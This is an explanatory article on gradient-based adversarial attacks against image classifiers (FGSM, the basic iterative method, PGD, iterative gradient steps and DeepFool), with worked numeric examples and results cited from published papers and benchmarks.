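# Iterative gradient attacks and DeepFool: how they work and why gradient magnitude matters

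## What is a gradient-based attack?

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "washer" or "sled dog". Many classifiers are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose constants (the parameters) come from training on labelled pictures. A network that labels ordinary photographs accurately can still mislabel one after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to see. An adversarial example is an input that has been changed slightly so that a model which classified the original correctly now gets it wrong. A gradient-based attack makes an adversarial example by calculating how the model's output would change if each pixel changed a little, then using the result to decide which pixels to raise and which to lower.

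*AttackBench* (2024), a benchmark for gradient-based attacks, compares more than 100 implementations and finds that very few outperform all the others. Three of the older attacks, the iterative sign-gradient attack, the iterative gradient attack and DeepFool, use the same few calculations, and a model with two input pixels is enough to show most of them.

All three are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, uses the term more broadly to mean full knowledge of the system, including its training data, which these three attacks don't use. Few real attackers have white-box access, and some don't seem to need it. In one case NIST describes, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked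 or blurred images without optimising anything. White-box attacks are useful mainly for measuring how well a model withstands the worst case, an attacker who sees everything.

### Logits, softmax and loss

The last layer of a classifier outputs one score per class, the logit, and the model's answer is the class with the largest logit. A function named softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

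pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The resulting probabilities are all positive and add up to one. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so they depend only on the differences between logits. The most important difference for an attack is the margin, which is the true class's logit minus the largest other logit. The model misclassifies the input once the margin falls below zero.

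Training also needs a measure of how badly the model did on a given picture, which for classifiers is usually the cross-entropy loss. When each picture has one correct label, this loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the true class (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016, *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*). A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

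Now the two-pixel model. A picture is a pair of pixel values (x₁, x₂), each between 0 and 1, and there are two classes, A and B. For a picture whose true class is A, the margin is

m(x) = 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.3

and the logits are m/2 for A and −m/2 for B, so that their difference is m. Take the picture (0.9, 0.4), which really is an A. Its margin is 2.7 − 0.4 − 0.3 = 2, its logits are 1 and −1, and softmax gives A a probability of 0.88. The loss is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. The model has this picture right, fairly comfortably.

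### The input gradient and the parameter gradient

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each quantity that could change. Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's parameters, which it adjusts while the pictures stay fixed. An attack uses the gradient of the same loss with respect to the input. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018), a set of lecture notes, describes an attack as holding the parameters fixed and searching for a small change to the input that makes the loss as large as possible.

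In the two-pixel model both gradients take a line of arithmetic. The loss depends on the picture only through the margin, and for two classes its slope with respect to the margin is −(1 − p), where p is the probability of the true class. Here that is −0.12. The margin in turn has slope 3 in x₁ and slope −1 in x₂. Multiplying the slopes gives the input gradient of the loss:

∇ₓL = −0.119 × (3, −1) ≈ (−0.36, 0.12)

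So lowering x₁ raises the loss, raising x₂ also raises it, and x₁ has three times the effect.

The parameters of this model are 3, −1 and −0.3. The margin's slopes with respect to them are 0.9, 0.4 and 1, which makes the parameter gradient about (−0.11, −0.05, −0.12). A training step would go against this gradient, raising all three parameters and increasing the model's confidence that the picture is an A. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and moves the picture along the input gradient. In a real network, backpropagation computes both gradients by working backwards from the loss through the layers. For an attack, it continues past the first layer to the pixels.

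Slopes describe very small changes, and an attack has to make changes of some definite size. Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Foolbox*, a paper on a software library of attacks, characterise gradient-based attacks by the approximation that bridges this gap. For a perturbation δ added to the input,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + δ · ∇ₓL(x)

where the last term means: multiply each pixel's change by that pixel's slope, and add up the results. The attack treats the loss as if it were a flat, tilted surface around the picture. (DeepFool does the same with the classifier's scores in place of the loss.) How far the approximation can be trusted depends on the model and on the distance moved.

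### Measuring the size of a perturbation

Without a limit on the size of the perturbation, an attack is trivial, since the attacker could replace the picture with a different one. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines two common measures of size. The L2 norm of a perturbation is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Lowering x₁ by 0.3 and raising x₂ by 0.4 gives an L2 norm of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 and an L-infinity norm of 0.4.

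With two pixels, the norms give similar values. With more pixels, one perturbation can be smaller than another by one norm and larger by the other. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), turning one pixel from black to white has a norm of 1 by either measure. Changing every pixel by 0.1 has an L-infinity norm of only 0.1 but an L2 norm of 2.8. Neither norm quite matches human perception, and Carlini and Wagner state that no distance metric captures perceptual similarity perfectly.

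The largest perturbation an attack may use is its budget, written ε (epsilon). Readers need to know a budget's norm and pixel scale to interpret it. Carlini and Wagner scale pixels from 0 to 1, while Kurakin and colleagues use the whole numbers from 0 to 255 found in image files, so an L-infinity budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale is about 0.063 on the 0-to-1 scale.

### The attacks of 2013

NIST traces attempts to evade classifiers back to 1988 and also cites work from 2004 on linear spam filters. Two groups independently began using gradient optimisation against neural networks in 2013.

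The first group, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), studied detectors for malicious PDF files in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper that first appeared in 2013. Their classifiers output a single score g(x), positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate", which has the same role as the margin above. The attacker starts from a malicious sample and takes steps of fixed length down the gradient of g. If a step takes the sample beyond a maximum distance from the original, the attacker moves it back to the edge of the permitted region. Biggio and colleagues pushed the score as low as the distance limit allowed, because a defender could move the threshold slightly to undo an attack that stopped just past the boundary.

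They also saw that descent can fail by ending on a flat region of g, far from any training data, where the score is still positive and there is no slope to follow. To counter this, they added a term that pulls the sample towards regions with many legitimate examples, though this makes the path less direct and so may make the change larger.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They chose a wrong label and looked for the perturbation with the smallest L2 norm that made the network predict it, while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. This problem is hard to solve exactly when the classifier is a neural network, so they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and the loss measured against the wrong label. They repeated the optimisation with different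 weights.

The two papers represent two families of attacks. A fixed-budget attack seeks a misclassification using a perturbation no larger than a given ε, while a minimum-norm attack, such as DeepFool, seeks the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

The perturbations that Szegedy and colleagues found caused far more errors than larger random noise. One of their networks, trained on the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, had a test error of 1.54%. Perturbations averaging 0.065 per pixel (root-mean-square, on a 0 to 1 scale) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Gaussian noise of size 0.3, more than four times larger, made it misclassify only 4.3% of them, so the direction of the change mattered far more than its size.

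### The fast gradient sign method

Running an optimiser many times for each picture is slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here y is the true label, and sign turns each entry of the gradient into +1 or −1 (or 0 if the entry is 0). Every pixel with a non-zero gradient changes by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. The method needs one pass of backpropagation and no search.

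Under an L-infinity limit, the attack should use only the sign of each slope and ignore its size. If the loss were linear, a perturbation δ would raise it by δ · ∇ₓL, a sum with one term per pixel. The L-infinity limit applies to each pixel separately, so changing one pixel a lot doesn't reduce how much the others can change. The best perturbation therefore changes every pixel by the full ε in the direction of its own slope, however shallow that slope is. The total gain is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. An L2 limit applies to all the pixels together, so a larger change to one leaves less for the others, and the best direction is the gradient itself.

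In the two-pixel model, the gradient is (−0.36, 0.12) and its sign is (−1, +1). With ε = 0.1, the step changes the picture from (0.9, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.5), and the margin drops from 2 to 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 1.6. If the attacker had moved along the gradient itself, scaled to fit the same limit, the change would have been (−0.1, +0.033). The margin would have dropped only to 1.67, because the second pixel would have changed by only a third of the allowed amount.

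With a margin of 1.6, the model still classifies the picture correctly. Each unit of ε reduces the margin by 4 (3 from the first pixel and 1 from the second), so the step reaches the boundary at ε = 0.5 and crosses it at larger values. At ε = 0.6, the picture becomes (0.3, 1.0), the margin is −0.4, and the model classifies it as B.

A budget of half the pixel range is a large change. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a much smaller change is enough when the image has more pixels. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size w, a sign step changes the output by ε·w·n, which grows with n while the L-infinity norm stays at ε. The two-pixel model has an average weight of 2. If a model had 784 pixels and weights of that size, a margin of 2 would disappear at ε ≈ 0.0013, about a third of one grey level in an ordinary image file. This example overstates the effect, since a trained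 model with that many inputs would probably have smaller weights, but more inputs do make the attack stronger. Random noise has much less effect because it raises some terms of the sum and lowers others, and on average these changes cancel.

Goodfellow and colleagues point out that for logistic regression, the simplest two-class model, no other perturbation within the L-infinity limit raises the loss more than FGSM's. The two-pixel model is a logistic regression, so the step above was the best available. On a logistic regression trained to distinguish handwritten 3s and 7s, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

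Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesised that they are close enough to linear for the same fast step to work. At ε = 0.25 on the full MNIST test set, a maxout network (whose units each output the largest of several linear functions) misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can still read the digits after this large change, since MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank. A much smaller ε can be enough for colour photographs. In one example from Goodfellow and colleagues, the classification given by GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time, changes at ε = 0.007.

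At 89.4%, the single step still failed on about one digit in ten, and some of those failures may be due to the limits of the step rather than the robustness of the network. FGSM computes the gradient once, at the original picture, and relies on it over the whole distance ε, but in a deep network the gradient changes along the way. Carlini and Wagner note that the method was designed to be fast and does not try to find the smallest perturbation. Mądry and colleagues discourage using it at all, for attacks or defences. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues addressed the problem by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient before each one.

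## How do the iterative sign-gradient and iterative gradient attacks work?

Kurakin and colleagues named their attack the basic iterative method (BIM). Other authors call it I-FGSM, IGSM or IGS, and all of these names refer to the iterative sign-gradient attack. It applies the FGSM step many times, with a small step size α in place of the full budget ε:

x₀ = x

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

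In each pass through the loop, the attack computes the input gradient at the current picture xₖ and moves every pixel by α in the direction of its slope's sign. Then it clips the result, pixel by pixel, with this rule for a new value x′ whose original value was x:

Clip(x′) = min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

The max raises any value that is too low, and the min lowers any value that is too high. With ε = 16, a pixel that started at 100 can end between 84 and 116, while one that started at 250 can end between 234 and 255. The limits depend on the original picture, not the previous step, so the perturbation stays within the budget however many iterations run.

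Kurakin and colleagues set α = 1, so each step changes a pixel by one grey level, and ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 10 steps for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. A pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches its limit in ε steps, so a few steps are left over. They chose this rule heuristically, to let the attack reach the limit while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

The rule works only for steps of one grey level. Villalba (2020), in *Source code for hyperion.torch.adv_attacks.iter_fgsm_attack*, adapts it to other step sizes and pixel scales by running 1.25 · ε/α steps, rounded down. Torchattacks, a PyTorch library of attacks, uses a 0-to-1 pixel scale and defaults to ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 10 steps, where Villalba's rule would give 5.

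Recomputing the gradient helps when the model is not linear. Suppose a model takes a single pixel x as input and has the margin 4|x − 0.4| − 0.3, which is negative, meaning the model is wrong, only between x = 0.325 and x = 0.475. A picture at x = 0.65 has a margin of 0.7, and the margin falls as x falls, so FGSM with ε = 0.4 lowers the pixel to 0.25. This step skips the band where the model is wrong and ends at a margin of 0.3. The iterative attack with α = 0.1 moves the pixel to 0.55 and then to 0.45, where the margin is −0.1.

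If the gradient for a pixel changes sign between steps, the next step moves that pixel's value back. The final perturbation can therefore be smaller than ε in many pixels, whereas FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε.

### Aiming for the least likely class

BIM pushes the picture away from its true class without choosing a particular wrong one. ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has so many classes that the network may only mistake one breed of sled dog for another, which Kurakin and colleagues considered uninteresting. They added a targeted version, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label. The target is the class to which the network gives the lowest probability on the original picture. For a well-trained classifier, this class usually looks nothing like the true one, so the attack might make the network mistake a dog for an aeroplane.

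The loop changes in two places:

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ − α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y_LL)))

The loss now uses the least likely label y_LL, and the plus sign becomes a minus sign, because the attacker wants to increase the probability the network assigns to this label. Kurakin and colleagues kept the step size and the number of steps the same.

### The comparison on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues tested FGSM, BIM and the least-likely-class attack against a pretrained Inception v3 classifier, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They varied ε from 2 to 128 on the 0-to-255 scale and measured how many images the network still classified correctly.

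FGSM roughly halved the accuracy even at the smallest ε. Raising ε further had almost no effect until ε = 32, after which accuracy slowly dropped to nearly zero at ε = 128. That late success matters little, since changes of that size also make the images unrecognisable to people. BIM did better than FGSM for ε below 48 and stopped improving beyond that. The least-likely-class attack made the network misclassify most images even at fairly small ε.

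They give these results as a graph, but they also printed exact accuracies for the smaller samples in a separate experiment with photographs:

| ε (0–255 scale) | FGSM | BIM | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35.3% | 28.4% | 20.6% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| 8 | 30.4% | 26.5% | 0.0% |
| 16 | 36.3% | 28.4% | 1.0% |

Each figure is the network's accuracy on a different random sample of 102 images. Accuracy on the unmodified images ranged from 71.6% to 85.3% between samples, so I wouldn't read much into a single figure such as BIM's 12.7% at ε = 4. But the order of the three attacks is the same in every row and matches the order on the full set.

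The ranking of the attacks reversed when Kurakin and colleagues printed the adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. At ε = 16, the network correctly classified 36% of the photographed FGSM images, 49% of the BIM images and 60% of the least-likely-class images. They suggest that the iterative attacks rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. FGSM may therefore work better for an attacker who has to go through a camera, although the iterative attacks are the better choice for one who can feed pixels directly to the model.

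### Projected gradient descent and the random start

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes the same loop as a form of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard method for optimising a function under a constraint. PGD takes a gradient step and then projects the result, moving it to the nearest permitted point. With an L-infinity budget, projecting is the same as clipping each pixel. With an L2 budget, it means shrinking the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer.

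Under an L-infinity budget, projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same loop as BIM, and the practical difference is where it starts. *Torchattacks* (2020), the paper on the PyTorch library, gives the starting point as x₀ = x + U(−ε, ε), where U is uniform random noise. BIM always starts from the original image and follows the same path, so running it again gives the same result. With random starts, an attacker can make several attempts and keep the best one.

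Further attempts help little if their results barely vary. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of five pictures from MNIST and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs. The runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final losses were very similar and had no extreme outliers. They conjecture that no attack using only gradients will find much better solutions than PGD, but concede that there may be isolated points with a much higher loss that PGD doesn't find.

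Restarts can still help when they reach similar losses, because a small difference can decide whether a picture crosses the boundary. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on PGD examples to make it more robust, then attacked it with ε = 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale. Its accuracy was 98.8% on clean digits, 95.6% under FGSM and 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps and one start. Running 100 steps lowered it to 91.8%, and running 100 steps from each of 20 starts lowered it to 89.3%, so an evaluation that stopped at 40 steps and one start would have overstated the network's accuracy by about four points. On a CIFAR10 network trained in the same way, with ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% after 20.

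Software libraries use these names loosely. Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, from the documentation for an older version, describes BIM as PGD without a random start, but its ProjectedGradientDescentAttack class doesn't use a random start either. In the current documentation, the random start is an option for both L-infinity attacks. By default, BIM takes 10 steps of ε/5 from the original picture, and PGD takes 40 steps of ε/30 from a random point. Reproducing a result therefore requires the step size, the number of steps and the starting point as well as the attack's name.

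### Steps along the gradient itself

The iterative gradient attack uses the same loop without the sign. Rauber and colleagues write its step with the raw gradient g = ∇ₓL(xₖ, y):

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · g

The other common form divides the gradient by its L2 norm first:

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

The raw and normalised gradient steps move in the same direction and differ only in length. The raw step has L2 length α‖g‖₂, so it shrinks and grows with the gradient, while the normalised step always has L2 length α. The sign step moves every pixel with a nonzero slope by α, regardless of the slope's size.

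| Step | Size of the step | If the gradient becomes 100 times smaller | If the gradient is exactly zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | L2 length α‖g‖₂ | 100 times shorter | No movement |
| L2-normalised | L2 length α | Unchanged | Division by zero |
| Sign | L-infinity length α | Unchanged | No movement |

Normalising a zero gradient would mean dividing by zero. The rai_toolbox library, which includes an optimiser with L2-normalised steps, prevents this with a constant of about 10⁻³⁸, and the step then leaves the image unchanged. Neither taking the sign nor normalising can recover a direction from a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero.

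The two-pixel model shows the difference in numbers. Its margin is 3x₁ − x₂ − 0.3, and the picture (0.9, 0.4) starts with a margin of 2. These are the margins for all three kinds of step with α = 0.1 and no limit on the total perturbation:

| Steps taken | Sign | L2-normalised | Raw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 1.24 |
| 6 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 1.02 |
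| 7 | – | −0.21 | 0.75 |
| 9 | – | – | 0.03 |
| 10 | – | – | −0.46 |

Each sign step reduces the margin by 0.4. After five steps the picture is (0.4, 0.9), on the boundary, and the sixth step moves it across to (0.3, 1.0). FGSM with ε = 0.6 reaches the same point in one step. The margin is linear, so the signs never change, and iterating has no advantage over FGSM here.

The raw attack starts slowly because the loss gradient is proportional to 1 − p, which is initially only 0.12. As p falls, the steps get longer, from an L2 length of 0.04 for the first to 0.16 for the tenth. A larger α would speed up the attack. With α = 1, it crosses the boundary in two steps, but the second is so long that it would take x₁ below zero without clipping.

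Comparing where each path meets the boundary is fairer than comparing the number of steps, since α means something different in each of the three methods. The sign path meets the boundary at (0.4, 0.9), a perturbation with an L-infinity norm of 0.5 and an L2 norm of 0.71. Both gradient paths head toward (0.3, 0.6), a perturbation with a larger L-infinity norm of 0.6 but a smaller L2 norm of 0.63.

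If the software averages the loss over a batch of 100 pictures instead of adding it up, every picture's gradient becomes 100 times smaller, though the model and its boundary don't change. The sign attack still needs six steps and the normalised attack seven, but the raw attack with α = 0.1 needs about 840.

This can happen with real networks too. AI Village's tutorial *Gradient Attacks* tries a single raw gradient step on a classifier. The step largely fails, and the perturbation is hard to see even when magnified ten times. The tutorial attributes this to very small gradients at the input end of the network. It says that repeating the raw step might work but could take hundreds of passes through the network, so it normalises the gradient instead. Mądry and colleagues had a similar practical reason for using sign steps, which make it easier to choose a step size.

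### How Foolbox scales its steps

Rauber and colleagues give the raw formula for Foolbox's iterative gradient attack, but add that the library tunes the step size internally to find the smallest perturbation. This tuning can make up for a small gradient by choosing a larger step size, but it can't fully replace normalisation, because the step size stays fixed during a run while the gradient changes.

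Foolbox later added a rewritten BIM with L-infinity, L1 and L2 versions, and release notes mirrored by PyUp recommend it over both older iterative attacks. By default, the rewritten attack searched over ε and the step size together, keeping their ratio constant, so it looked for the smallest budget that works instead of using a fixed one. In the current documentation, the L2 version sets its step size as a fraction of ε, 0.2 by default. This fraction determines the length of a step only if the gradient has a known length, so the current code presumably normalises the gradient. The formula in the original paper is weaker evidence about the older code, since a published formula can leave out a rescaling that the program performs.

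CleverHans, another collection of attacks, has caused the same confusion. In a GitHub discussion, a user reported finding no normalisation in its PGD code, whereas code released by Mądry's group did normalise. A commenter defended the CleverHans version as the strict definition of projected gradient descent. These are users' readings of the code, but they show that two programs labelled "PGD" can respond quite differently to a small gradient.

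### Why sign steps can go round in circles

Near a smooth peak of the loss, the gradient approaches zero, so raw gradient steps get shorter and, with a suitable α, the attack can settle there. Sign steps have a fixed size, so the attack repeatedly overshoots the peak and reverses direction instead of settling.

Suppose a perturbation of two pixels starts at (0, 0) with an L-infinity budget of 0.4 and sign steps of 0.1. The loss has a single peak at (0.05, 0.6), outside the budget. The second pixel rises by 0.1 per step until it reaches 0.4, where clipping holds it. The first pixel alternates between 0.1 and 0 because each step carries it past the peak's value of 0.05. From the fourth step on, the perturbation alternates between (0, 0.4) and (0.1, 0.4) without making further progress.

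*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) uses this behaviour to save computation. Its version of PGD starts from the original picture and stores a short numerical fingerprint of every perturbation it visits. It stops with a success as soon as the model misclassifies the picture, and with a failure as soon as a perturbation repeats. Stopping at a repeat does not change the result. The loop has no randomness after its start and does not use earlier gradients, so the same point always leads to the same next point, and the model has already classified every point in the cycle correctly.

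They tested it on twelve models trained to resist attacks, with a limit of 1,000 steps per picture and a step size of ε/4. The measured accuracy was identical to that of ordinary PGD on every model. The savings in steps varied a great deal:

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 90–92% on four, 42% on one |
| CIFAR10 | 3 | 95–96% on two, 46% on one |
| CIFAR100 | 4 | About 96% on two, under 2% on two |

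On the two CIFAR100 models with almost no savings, the attack ran for all 1,000 steps without a repeat on most of the pictures that resisted it. Checking for cycles increased the running time on these models by up to 2%.

The large savings come from pictures that the attack never manages to change. When it did succeed, it was usually quick, with a median of two or three steps on every model. Ordinary PGD still spends the full 1,000 steps on each picture that resists, and Doldo and colleagues report that the standard implementations in Foolbox, CleverHans and a third library, ART, also keep going after a success. (The older Foolbox documentation lists stopping at the first success as the default.)

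An attacker can also use the saved steps for new random starts. When Doldo and colleagues restarted PGD after each cycle, within a total of 500 steps, accuracy on the seven CIFAR models dropped by at most 0.34 percentage points. They also ran Auto-PGD, which avoids cycles by adapting its step size and using momentum, a running average of past gradients. Plain PGD with cycle detection lowered accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five of the seven models, although the researchers hadn't tuned Auto-PGD for them.

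## How does DeepFool find a small perturbation?

For the iterative sign-gradient and iterative gradient attacks, someone has to choose a step size and usually a budget. DeepFool instead calculates the length of each step from the model. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) designed it to measure how far a picture is from the nearest input that the network labels differently. Szegedy and colleagues had already searched for this distance with a general-purpose optimiser, but DeepFool is faster because it uses the geometry of the decision boundary, the set of inputs where two classes tie for the largest logit.

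### One step on a linear model

For a linear model with two classes, the smallest perturbation has an exact formula. The margin is f(x) = w · x + b, where w is the list of slopes. In the two-pixel model, w = (3, −1) and b = −0.3. The boundary is the line where f = 0 (a hyperplane with more pixels), and w is perpendicular to it.

Moving a distance d directly against w lowers the margin by d‖w‖₂, so the margin reaches zero at d = f/‖w‖₂. Every other direction lowers it more slowly and needs a longer move. The smallest perturbation in the L2 norm is therefore

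r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

For the picture (0.9, 0.4), the margin is 2 and ‖w‖₂² is 9 + 1 = 10, so r = −0.2 × (3, −1) = (−0.6, 0.2), which has an L2 length of 0.63. Adding r moves the picture to (0.3, 0.6), which is on the boundary. The raw and normalised gradient attacks were moving towards the same point. The raw attack took ten steps to cross the boundary there and the normalised attack took seven, while DeepFool reaches it in one.

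Multiplying all the logits by 10 doesn't change this step. The margin becomes 20, w becomes (30, −10) and ‖w‖₂² becomes 1,000, so r is still −0.02 × (30, −10) = (−0.6, 0.2). But it almost stops the raw gradient attack, because the model now gives class A a probability within about two billionths of 1, and the L2 norm of the loss gradient falls from 0.38 to less than a ten-millionth.

DeepFool has this advantage only if it works on the logits. Suppose f were the difference between the two softmax probabilities. In the original two-pixel model, that difference is 0.76 and its gradient is 0.21 × (3, −1), so the step would be (−1.09, 0.36). That step is nearly twice as long as necessary and takes x₁ below zero. With the logits multiplied by 10, the step would be millions of times longer than the pixel range. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, runs DeepFool on the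 logits.

### Repeating the step on a nonlinear model

In a deep network, the slopes change from place to place. DeepFool approximates the margin near the current picture xᵢ by a linear function,

f(xᵢ + r) ≈ f(xᵢ) + ∇f(xᵢ) · r

and takes the shortest step that makes this approximation zero:

rᵢ = −f(xᵢ) · ∇f(xᵢ) / ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖₂²

DeepFool then recomputes the margin and its gradient at the new picture and repeats the step until the label changes. The perturbation is the sum of all the steps.

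With a single pixel, DeepFool is Newton's method for finding where a curve crosses zero, which follows the tangent to zero and then draws a new tangent to the curve at that point. With many pixels, there is one equation and many unknowns, so the linear approximation is zero at many points, and DeepFool chooses the nearest. Mathematicians call this variant the normal flow method. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also describe DeepFool as gradient descent with a step size that adapts at each iteration.

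Take a model with one pixel and the margin f(x) = x² − 0.25, which is negative below x = 0.5. DeepFool starts at x = 0.9:

| Iteration | Pixel value | Margin | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.5600 | −0.3111 |
| 1 | 0.5889 | 0.0968 | −0.0822 |
| 2 | 0.5067 | 0.0068 | −0.0067 |
| 3 | 0.5000 | 0.00004 | −0.00004 |

The pixel gets very close to 0.5 but never crosses it, because the tangent to this curve always reaches zero slightly too early. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that DeepFool often ends on the boundary in this way, so they multiply the final perturbation by 1 + η, with η = 0.02. Here, this overshoot changes the perturbation from −0.400 to −0.408, so the pixel ends at 0.492 and the margin is −0.008.

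A convergence proof in *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) explains why the steps shrink quickly. Suppose the norm of the margin's gradient is always at least ζ, and the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance. Then the length of each step is at most β/(2ζ) times the square of the previous step's length. In the one-pixel example, β is 2 and ζ is 1, so the factor is 1. The first step is 0.311, so the second can be at most 0.311², or about 0.097, and it is actually 0.082. The proof also requires the picture to start close enough to the boundary, and it does not cover regions where the gradient vanishes.

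### Choosing among many classes

A network with many classes has a boundary between its current answer and each alternative. Call the current answer A. For every other class k, DeepFool estimates the distance to the boundary as

|f_k − f_A| / ‖∇f_k − ∇f_A‖₂

where f_k and f_A are now logits. The numerator is the amount by which k trails A, and the denominator is the rate at which the best direction closes that gap. DeepFool picks the class with the smallest ratio and takes the two-class step towards its boundary. For a linear classifier, this gives the exact minimum, because the region labelled A has flat sides and the formula finds the nearest one.

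The class with the second-highest logit doesn't always have the nearest boundary. Suppose the logits are 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for B, and the gradient differences from A have norms of 1 for C and 4 for B. Dividing the logit gaps by these norms gives estimated distances of 1/1 = 1 to the boundary with C and 2/4 = 0.5 to the boundary with B, so DeepFool steps towards B. It repeats this comparison at every iteration and may switch to another class.

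The comparison needs a gradient for every class considered, which takes a lot of computation on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes, so implementations often limit the number of classes. *TabAttackBench* uses 10 candidate classes, at most 50 iterations and the original overshoot of 0.02. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) also lists the number of classes as a setting, along with a termination criterion that guards against vanishing updates. Leaving out a class can lengthen the perturbation if that class has the nearest boundary.

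CleverHans offers DeepFool only as an untargeted attack, since the method chooses the wrong class. An attacker could make it targeted by fixing the wrong class k in advance, but would usually need a larger perturbation.

### The L-infinity version

Under the L-infinity norm, the best step uses only the signs of the slopes, as in FGSM. Changing every pixel by t then lowers the margin by t‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁, the L1 norm of w, is the sum of the absolute slopes. The margin reaches zero when t = f/‖w‖₁, so the step becomes

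r = −f(x) · sign(w) / ‖w‖₁

In the two-pixel model, ‖w‖₁ is 3 + 1 = 4 and the step is (−0.5, 0.5). The picture lands on the boundary at (0.4, 0.9), the same point the sign attack reached after five steps of 0.1. With several classes, DeepFool also has to use the L1 norm to compare the distances to their boundaries, so it may choose a different class than the L2 version does.

### The original comparison with other attacks

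Moosavi-Dezfooli et al. compared DeepFool with FGSM and the method of Szegedy et al. on six networks. They measured the size of each perturbation as its L2 norm divided by the L2 norm of the image, then averaged this ratio over the test set (the validation set for ImageNet).

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | Szegedy and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.12 |
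| Network in Network, CIFAR10 | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.024 |
| LeNet, CIFAR10 | 0.030 | 0.13 | 0.039 |
| CaffeNet, ImageNet | 0.0027 | 0.035 | – |
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.0019 | 0.047 | – |

On GoogLeNet, the average DeepFool perturbation was about one five-hundredth the size of the picture, and FGSM's was 25 times larger. DeepFool usually needed fewer than three iterations. It took 0.8 seconds per picture on GoogLeNet, ten times as long as FGSM.

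The factor of 25 overstates how much better DeepFool's directions are. FGSM's sign step suits the L-infinity norm, but it is longer than necessary in the L2 norm, which this table uses. In a linear model with n pixels, the smallest FGSM perturbation that reaches the boundary has an L2 norm √n · ‖w‖₂/‖w‖₁ times that of DeepFool's. This ratio is only 1.12 in the two-pixel model, but it would be about 10 if nearly all of the slope were spread evenly over 1% of the pixels.

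The choice of ε also put FGSM at a disadvantage. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the smallest ε at which the network misclassified 90% of the data, because FGSM could not reach 100% on some datasets even with a very large ε. The 90% value has to be large enough to fool the network on some fairly resistant pictures, and FGSM applies it to the easy ones too, whereas DeepFool finds a separate distance for each picture.

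The DeepFool paper also compares the L-infinity version of DeepFool with FGSM on the four smaller networks. DeepFool's perturbations were again smaller, by a factor of about 2 to 3, compared with 3.5 to 5 in the L2 norm. For LeNet on MNIST, for example, the values were 0.10 for DeepFool and 0.26 for FGSM. The comparison kept the 90% rule for FGSM and did not include ImageNet, where the L2 gap had been largest.

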